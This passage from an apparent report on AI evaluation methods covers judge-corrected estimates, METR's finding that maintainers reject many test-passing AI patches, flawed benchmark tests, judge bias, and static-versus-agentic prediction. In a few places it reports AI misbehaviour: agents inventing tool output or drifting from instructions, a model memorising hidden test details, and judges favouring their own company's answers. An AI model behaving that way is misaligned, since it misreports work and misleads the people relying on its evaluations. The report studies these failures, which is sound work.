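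$$p^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_G}{c_F}\cdot\frac{D}{\text{Var}(F) - D}}.$$

If $D$ is at least $\text{Var}(F) \times c_F/(c_F + c_G)$, the cheap rater isn't worth using at full weight and the developer should buy only expensive ratings.

Suppose a human rating costs $5, a judge's rating costs 5 cents, and humans approve half of all answers, so $\text{Var}(F) = 0.25$. A budget of $1,000 would buy 200 human ratings. The table shows the best way to spend it for judges of different quality.

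| Judge disagrees with humans on | Answers the judge rates | Answers humans rate | Equivalent number of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,333 | 167 | 694 |
| 10% | 2,182 | 178 | 397 |
| 20% | 952 | 190 | 227 |
| 25% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Even with an excellent judge, the developer should spend more than 80% of the money on human ratings. A few thousand of the judge's ratings cost less than 40 human ones, and once the developer has that many, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. A judge that agrees with people on three answers out of four adds nothing here at full weight, because its correlation with the human ratings is only 0.5. It would help a little with a smaller weight.

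The developer can improve the estimate by asking for human ratings more often where the judge is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of a human rating should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 100%. If a judge errs on 2% of easy questions and 32% of hard ones, a sixteenfold difference, people should rate answers to hard questions four times as often. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer divides each correction by the chance that the case had of getting a human rating. A correction from a case with a 10% chance therefore counts ten times, to account for the nine similar cases that nobody checked.

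Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of paired chatbot answers, by estimating how often GPT-4's answer was better than Claude 2.1's. They reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required. However, the "expensive" rater was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they treated its majority vote over ten attempts as the truth. A small model may predict a larger one more easily than it predicts people. The researchers had also estimated the judge's error rates in advance from comparisons between other chatbots.

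In another test, they used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the document it cited. They collected 200 of these labels at the start to learn how the judge behaved. Combining the judge's ratings with human labels still beat using human labels alone, but choosing which cases to send to humans by the judge's uncertainty was barely better than choosing at random, because that uncertainty didn't predict the judge's errors well enough. A hypothetical version that chose cases using the true errors often did much better, so there is room for improvement. For now, a developer starting on a new task can expect to get most of the gain by choosing cases at random.

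### When the correction fails

The most common mistake is pairing the wrong cases. A laboratory might run real tests only on scenes that are easy to set up, or skip the ones that could break the robot. If the simulator is less accurate in the skipped scenes, the correction is wrong, and collecting more pairs in the same way won't help. Luo and colleagues warn that companies tend to collect driving data from "interesting" or dangerous situations, where a simulator's errors may differ from those in ordinary traffic. Cases can have different chances of selection, as in the method for choosing human ratings, as long as evaluators know those chances and none is zero. If evaluators pick cases based on the proxy's results and don't correct for it, they introduce verification bias. Song and colleagues find that when the chance that a reference result is missing depends on the result itself, every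 method they tried gives a biased answer, including a plain average of the reference results.

SureSim's data show how hard it is to confirm that the objects tested in reality and those tested only in simulation are alike. The real objects were toy kitchen items, and the extra simulated ones came from a library, because no large collection exists in which every real object has a digital copy. SureSim removed library objects with no real counterpart and found that the two groups' simulated scores looked similar. For π0 at the four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the real objects' copies and 0.77 for the library objects. The correction treats this gap as chance and lowers the estimated real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. If the library objects are harder, that estimate is wrong for toy kitchen items, and the narrower interval is built around the wrong number. Comparing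 the proxy's average in the two groups is an easy check for any evaluator, although a match doesn't prove that the groups are alike.

Rare events cause a different problem. Suppose a car crashes in one scene out of 10,000. A random sample of 100 pairs will contain no real crash about 99% of the time. If the simulator shows no crash in those scenes either, every difference is zero, so the correction and its estimated uncertainty are also zero. The corrected crash rate then equals the simulator's, with a misleadingly narrow interval around it. By the same $3/n$ rule that Kalra and Paddock's calculation used for miles without a death, 100 matching pairs show only that the simulator's result differs from the real one in fewer than about 3% of scenes, a limit 300 times the crash rate.

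More common events, such as hard braking or passing within a metre of another car, give the correction more data, but the evaluator then also needs evidence that those events predict crashes. Sampling dangerous scenes more often and giving each one less weight would also help, if the evaluator can identify them in advance.

An evaluator may need to know about the worst cases, which even an accurate average doesn't show. Sim2Val's driving test produced a precise estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle. But software that usually keeps ten metres away and occasionally passes within ten centimetres can have the same average as software that always keeps a safe distance. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measures of the worst cases to future work. Prediction-powered inference can estimate a quantile, such as the distance the car keeps in all but 1% of scenes, but only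 one pair in 100 will fall below that distance, so the evaluator needs far more pairs than for an average.

Errors can also cancel out between groups. Imagine a simulator that understates a delivery robot's success rate by 5 percentage points during the day and overstates it by 20 at night. If 80% of deliveries happen during the day, the average error is zero. The corrected overall success rate will be right, but a manager who uses the simulator to decide whether to expand the night service will overestimate the night success rate by 20 points. To correct the night figure separately, the company needs enough pairs from night deliveries, and a random sample of 100 deliveries will contain only about 20.

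## Does work that passes an automated grader satisfy the people who would use it?

AI developers usually grade coding agents by running automated tests on the code they produce. The tests are cheap and repeatable, but a project's own developers want more from new code than passing tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which such developers accepted only about 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, so strict reviewing explains part of the high rejection rate for AI-written changes.

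### What a test-based grader checks

The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that a human developer has since resolved. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives the request and the code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second set passed before and after the fix, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything else. The model can't see the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

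Tests run the code, so they can detect only differences in what the code does. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. One task is to add a function, LOG_WARNING, to handle every warning that a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there.

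Tests can also miss mistakes in behaviour. Developers write tests to check one particular fix, and a different fix may go wrong in a way nobody thought to test.

### METR's study of maintainers

A *maintainer* decides which changes a project accepts. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 problems, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The AI patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR asked them to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any.

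The maintainers in METR's study weren't told who had written each patch. This matters because reviewers often hold AI code to a higher standard. A survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found this even for code that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The blinding was imperfect, since AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a patch that is already in the project.

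A project's decision to accept an AI patch is weak evidence of the patch's quality, although counting those decisions would have taken less work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 patches in which agents tried to make software faster. Projects accepted 57% of them. In 306 cases, the person who had run the agent also approved the patch, usually within an hour and almost always without comment.

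### Correcting for strict reviewers

Every human patch in METR's study had already been merged into its project, yet the maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of them, partly because maintainers differ in taste. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The grader's scores don't need this adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

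Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply the following average scores:

| | Grader | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| With adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

This is the correction that Fiedler tested on language-model judges, with the added assumption that reviewers never accept a bad patch. If the maintainers mistakenly accepted 10% of the bad patches they saw, the true share of acceptable AI patches would be about 29% instead of 33%. The adjusted AI scores could instead be too low if maintainers approved some human patches because they recognised them, since the 68% would then be too high.

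The 68% also comes from only 47 patches. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but even 16 points is a large gap.

To save time, METR counted nearly all patches that failed the tests as rejected, without asking the maintainers. This could cause verification bias. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR didn't choose these patches at random.

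### Why the gap is firmer than the trend

The 24.2-point gap is about nine times its standard error. It also appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it means satisfying the maintainers. These two figures are much less precise than the gap in points, because most of the benchmark's problems are of similar length.

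It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The grader's score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted score, but the standard error was 5.5 points and the trends were based on only five models. Without GPT-5, the one model that wasn't the best available when it came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' score rose faster than the grader's.

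A growing gap between the grader's score and the maintainers' adjusted score wouldn't show that newer models write worse patches. Suppose the maintainers' adjusted score is always 58% of the grader's, roughly the average in this study. When the grader's score rises from 30% to 65%, the gap widens from about 13 points to 27, even though a patch that passes the tests is as likely to be acceptable as before.

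### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code or for failing to solve the problem. The last is the most serious, because such a patch is a false pass even if all you want is working code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more test-passing patches from it that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's. But Opus 4 passed the tests on many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed them, and fell short there only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

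How much a rejection matters depends on how long the patch takes to fix. In a smaller study, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large projects, and it passed the tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 patches and judged none acceptable as is, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests, and three had inadequate documentation. The researchers estimated that a developer would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each patch that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work. These are rough guesses about four patches, but they suggest that a rejected patch can still save time.

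METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The study also covered only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The models are now old, and Joel Becker, one of the researchers, cautions in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly. The 24-point gap is good evidence that passing the tests did not mean satisfying a maintainer in 2025, but it is not an estimate of the gap for current models.

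### Tests that reject correct work

Automated tests can also be too strict. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, software developers screened every problem to remove tests that would reject valid fixes, but some remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

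One problem asks for a change to a diagram tool so that it shows the data types programmers write in their code. The human fix included a new function named get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. The Decoder reported the share as 59.4% of the whole benchmark, but that figure covers only the 138 audited problems. OpenAI had picked ones that a strong model often failed, which is where unfair tests are most likely. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If the tests rejected more good patches than METR's small check suggested, the maintainers would have accepted some of them, and the true gap is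 smaller than 24 points.

A model can still pass an unfair test if its training data included the human fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate version of the software that introduced it. On problems like this, a higher score may reflect better memory of the original project rather than programming ability.

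OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

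Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that score, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks.

The two kinds of error can partly cancel. VentureBeat reports an audit in which SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. The figures are uncertain because the audit used a language model to judge which patches were correct, and Datacurve, which ran the audit, was promoting a competing benchmark. If the figures are right and half of a model's 1,000 patches are correct, the tests would reject 120 correct patches and accept about 42 wrong ones, giving a score of 42% instead of 50%. Maintainers might then reject half of the 500 correct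 patches for poor quality, leaving only 25% of all the patches acceptable, so the score would understate how many patches work but overstate how many maintainers would accept.

Flawed tests may do less damage to comparisons between agents. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined a benchmark in which 25 of 98 tasks had tests that depended on a name or file path an agent couldn't have inferred. Parts of the software with such tests failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without them. Removing the affected tests shifted some scores but left the ranking of agents largely intact. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on the tasks that pass the audit. Readers could then see whether the flaws change the ranking.

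### How to measure a judge's agreement with experts

Tests can't grade the readability of code or the quality of a legal argument, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. Cognition's benchmark combines both methods. More than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require before accepting a patch. Lu and colleagues turned those requirements into tests where they could and had a language model check many of the rest. This brings the grader closer to a maintainer's standards if the model applies them as a maintainer would.

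The share of cases on which a judge and a human expert agree can be misleading. If an expert approves 90% of answers and a judge approves 90% at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The random judge has a kappa of 0, and a judge that always agrees with the expert has a kappa of 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, found that raw agreement overstated their ability to tell good answers from bad by tens of percentage points. Two judges also gave nearly the same verdicts every time but were strongly influenced by the order in which they saw the answers.

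Agreement between automated judges and human graders varies widely between tasks. In *SecRespond* (2026), AI agents investigated computer systems that hackers had broken into, and automated judges scored their work against a list of checkpoints. A security expert scored a sample without seeing the judges' scores, and agreement between the two was 0.94 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On 15 legal answers written by language models, *BenGER* (2026) found a kappa of only 0.40 between the judge and human graders on whether an answer should pass. Replacing the judge changed the scores but not the order of the systems, so the judge would be more useful for choosing a system than for predicting how many of its answers a human grader would pass.

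### Average agreement can hide favouritism

Suppose experts prefer chatbot A's answer to B's in 520 of 1,000 comparisons. One judge disagrees with the experts at random in 20% of cases. It reverses 104 of A's wins and 96 of B's, so A still wins, with 512. A second judge disagrees in only 10% of cases, but every disagreement turns a win for A into a win for B. A now has 420 wins and looks clearly worse. The second judge has higher agreement and a higher kappa (0.80 compared with 0.60), but it ranks the wrong chatbot first. Fiedler's shared correction failed similarly, because the judge's errors differed between the two models.

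Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on. Han and Kim then ranked the chatbots by each judge's verdicts and by the users' votes. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often each judge favoured a company's chatbots than the users did.

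| Judge | Kappa | Pairs of chatbots in the wrong order (of 36) | Anthropic's chatbots | Google's chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.20 | 6 | +10.1 | +8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.22 | 6 | +7.2 | +9.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.27 | 2 | −10.4 | +12.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.05 | 15 | +24.5 | −11.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.30 | 2 | −11.0 | +15.5 |

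The kappas are low partly because each pair got only one vote, from an ordinary user. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites only 66% agreement between people on Chatbot Arena. Random disagreement mostly averages out over many votes, which helps explain how two judges with kappas of about 0.3 could produce nearly the same ranking as the voters.

Flash-Lite had the highest kappa, but it also favoured the chatbots of its own company, Google, more than any other judge did. Some of this may not be favouritism, because Haiku, a rival company's model, favoured Google's chatbots almost as much. The voters ranked Google's and OpenAI's chatbots in the top four places, and a judge that makes fewer random errors than a single voter will give the best chatbots more wins than the voters did.

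That explanation doesn't work for Opus and Sonnet, which favoured Anthropic's chatbots although the voters put them in the bottom three places. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, compared with seventh among voters. They may favour answers like their own, or give more weight to accuracy and less to presentation than the voters did. Experts would have to rate the same answers to settle which explanation is right.

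Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may also give its own answers high scores when they are better, or when it is lenient with everyone (*Play Favorites*, 2025). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than other judges ranked that same answer. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. To test this, researchers can check whether the judge is equally likely to choose a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Whichever explanation is right, the comparison between systems can be wrong.

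Adding a judge from another company doesn't reliably remove a bias. Haiku and Flash-Lite each chose the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 pairs of chatbots for which the voters had a clear preference, and both got the same pair wrong. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't remove a bias either. Han and Kim found that on 8 of the 23 pairs, Opus couldn't reliably reproduce the voters' preference at any sample size they tried, up to 100 comparisons per pair.

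Expert ratings of a random sample of each system's answers would reveal whether the automated judge favors one system over another, but detecting this bias takes more ratings than checking overall agreement. If the judge disagrees with experts on 20% of yes-or-no ratings, the developer needs about 160 expert ratings per system before a 10-point difference between two systems in the judge's average error, counting overrating as positive and underrating as negative, is twice its standard error.

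## Do static benchmarks predict how AI agents perform on long tasks?

Most benchmark tasks are much shorter than the work people want AI systems to do, and even perfect grading would not fix that. A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of questions that a model answers one at a time, usually in a single response. In an *agentic trial*, the model works in a live environment such as a code repository or a web browser, and each action affects what it sees next. Static benchmark scores predict the rough order of models in many agentic trials, but they are much worse at predicting how often an agent will finish a long task or which of two similar models will do better.

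MMLU, a static benchmark, consists of multiple-choice exam questions. GAIA, an agentic benchmark, has questions that a model can answer only by browsing the web and using other tools. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists failures that an exam can't reveal: an agent may fail to use a tool, invent a tool's output, drift away from its instructions or give in to a manipulative user. Its goal may also be unclear. For example, someone who reports a software bug often describes only a symptom, so the agent has to find the cause and decide how much code to change. But an agent can run its code, see an error message and try again, which a model answering an exam question usually can't do.

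In some trials, agents now work for weeks at a time. One example is MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, in which agents rebuild real programs from scratch. In July 2026 the best model scored 56%.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability $p^{50}$. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to $s$ is

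$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Reliability per step | Success on 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the error rate and doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete, but adds only one point to a static benchmark score. On 1,000 questions, that is about ten more correct answers, with a standard error of about five, so an evaluator could easily dismiss the gain as luck.

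The formula leaves out recovery from mistakes. If an agent that is 98% reliable per step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 99.8% per step, and it completes 90% of 50-step tasks instead of 36%. A test that accepts only one answer per question can't measure how often an agent repairs its mistakes.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Imagine an agent that never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 96% of steps right on the other half. Its average per-step reliability is still 98%, but it completes 56% of 50-step tasks. It completes 50% of 200-step tasks, whereas the formula predicts 2%.

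Real agents' failures seem to concentrate in particular tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each attempt, the eight-attempt rate would be under 2%.

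### Mistakes that make later work harder

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning to test whether reliability stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

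The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more likely models were to make a new one at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only whether the latest addition was correct. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response. A constant error rate may therefore be a reasonable approximation for models that reason before answering, but a bad one for models that don't.

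To find out whether an agent has such a problem on realistic work, evaluators need a prediction to compare with. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose testing the agent on each stage of a task separately, starting from a correct state, and multiplying the success rates. If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, something about the longer task is making the stages harder. They summarise the gap as

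$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}},$$

which is about 1.4 here. A value near zero means that the long task is no harder than its parts suggest. A positive value doesn't show the cause, which could be a damaged codebase, a cluttered conversation history or a forgotten goal.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough version of this comparison. It contains 100 chains of real software bugs whose fixes change overlapping code, and nearly every chain is three bugs long. Seven models attempted each bug under two conditions. They solved 58.9% of bugs when the project's developers had already fixed the earlier ones, and 36.5% when the models had to build on their own earlier fixes.

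The first bug in a chain was about equally hard in both conditions, but the gap grew with each later bug. In one setup, models solved 68% of third bugs when they started from the developers' code and 21% when they started from their own. Later fixes usually failed because an earlier one was incomplete. In one project, the developers had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two mentioned in the bug report, and a later test failed because it depended on changes to the other three. Some of these failures may be due to overly strict tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

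The share of chains in which a model solved every bug fell only from 20% to 17%, so $\Gamma$ is about 0.16. If each bug had an independent 36.5% chance of being solved, only about 5% of three-bug chains would have succeeded. Agents that fixed the early bugs properly did almost as well on the next one as they would have from the developers' code, while an early failure usually caused later ones. Separate tests therefore predicted fairly well how often an agent would finish a whole chain, but they greatly overestimated how much useful work it would do in the chains it didn't finish.

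### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

METR summarises an agent's results on tasks of different lengths as a *time horizon*, the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, as in the 50-step example. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would then be about a third of its 50% horizon.

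Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind in February 2026 after a new analysis found that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant risk predicts. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show that the risk falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. For example, the imaginary agent with two kinds of task has failed nearly all the hard ones by step 200, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy.

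Evaluators can learn more by running each task several times, because two attempts at the same task will tend to end the same way if tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao used this idea on METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. In the older of two data releases, the risk seems to rise for the five strongest models. That conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer release the result depends on whether METR timed people doing the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

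The choice of curve matters to anyone who needs a highly reliable agent. Two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord notes that one puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length the other does. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

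### Few benchmarks come with a check against realistic work

*Predictive validity* is how well a test's results predict performance in another setting or at a later time. To measure it, researchers need paired results from the test and from the performance it is meant to predict. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, found that most benchmark designers don't report any. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

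Just over half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. The standard was lenient, since designers could meet it by suggesting that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only 0.52 on a measure similar to kappa. The review counted what papers reported, so it doesn't show that the other benchmarks are invalid.

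### A few factors explain most scores

A benchmark can predict results on other benchmarks even if nobody designed it to, because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Researchers describe this pattern with *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for many scores. In the simplest version, the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

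$$s_{ij} = m_j + b_j\, g_i + e_{ij},$$

where $m_j$ is the benchmark's average score, $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $b_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% in a different dataset, with up to three factors that mattered.

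If a new test also depends mainly on $g$, the old scores will put most models in the right order on it. But if scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a rank correlation of 0.73 will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders nearly a quarter of the time. This will happen more often when the models have similar general ability, because their order then depends mostly on $e_{ij}$, and these are the comparisons developers most need to predict. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models released several years apart inflates these correlations, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost anything.

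A new kind of task may also depend on abilities that existing tests barely measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in five static benchmarks. But the correlation between HumanEval, a test of short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04, a figure that may be based on as few as five models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, models scored high on a second component if they were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. This component was small and only borderline significant, but if it is real, a developer who chose between two otherwise similar models by their mathematics scores could pick the worse agent.

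### The same models on both kinds of test

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *PACE*. For each of four agentic benchmarks, they searched nearly 60,000 questions from 19 static benchmarks for the 100 that best predicted its scores. Three of the agentic benchmarks involve software and the fourth is GAIA. To test the method, they left out each of 14 models in turn, chose the questions using the other 13 and predicted the missing model's score.

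| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The predicted ranking of the models was fairly accurate overall. It was least accurate on SWE-bench Verified, even though the average error was smallest there, which can happen when models have similar scores. The results may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the 14 models included closely related ones, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the researchers left one out, they could still use data from the other.

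SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 65 of the 100 questions that best predicted scores on it tested visual understanding, and only 7 tested writing code. Song, Sutawika and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions didn't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The visual questions probably predict the score because they reflect general ability, so a developer who trained a model on them might raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing bugs.

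Static questions that resemble part of an agent's work don't always predict how well it performs. Agents have to keep track of long histories, but *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models and found only weak correlations between tests of reading long documents and agentic results, with almost none for coding and tool use. Scores on *APTBench* (2025), a static test of the skills agents need, did track later results on SWE-bench Verified, and more closely after its designers removed the questions with very long texts.

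Jin and colleagues' results for the seven models in *ChainSWE* let us check whether a short agentic trial is a safer proxy for a longer one. The table gives each model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests one software problem at a time, and the share of bugs the model solved in the chains with the simplest scaffold.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Building on developers' fixes | Building on its own fixes |
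|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 69.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.4% | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.1% | 64.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.4% | 61.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 64.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 61.8% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.4% | 42.8% | 29.6% |

The last two columns have a rank correlation of 0.86, so testing bugs separately gave a good idea of which models would do best in sequence. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from third place to fifth. But the correlation between SWE-Bench Pro and the last column was only 0.13. GPT-5.4-nano had the lowest score on SWE-Bench Pro but came second in the chains.

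Differences between scaffolds may explain much of this. When Jin and colleagues switched to a scaffold that passes file editing to a separate model, GPT-5.4-nano's score on bugs with the developers' earlier fixes fell from 64.8% to 37.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell by one point. A company choosing a model for long tasks would therefore learn more from short trials in its own scaffold than from published scores on a similar benchmark.

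### Why agentic tests are hard to shrink

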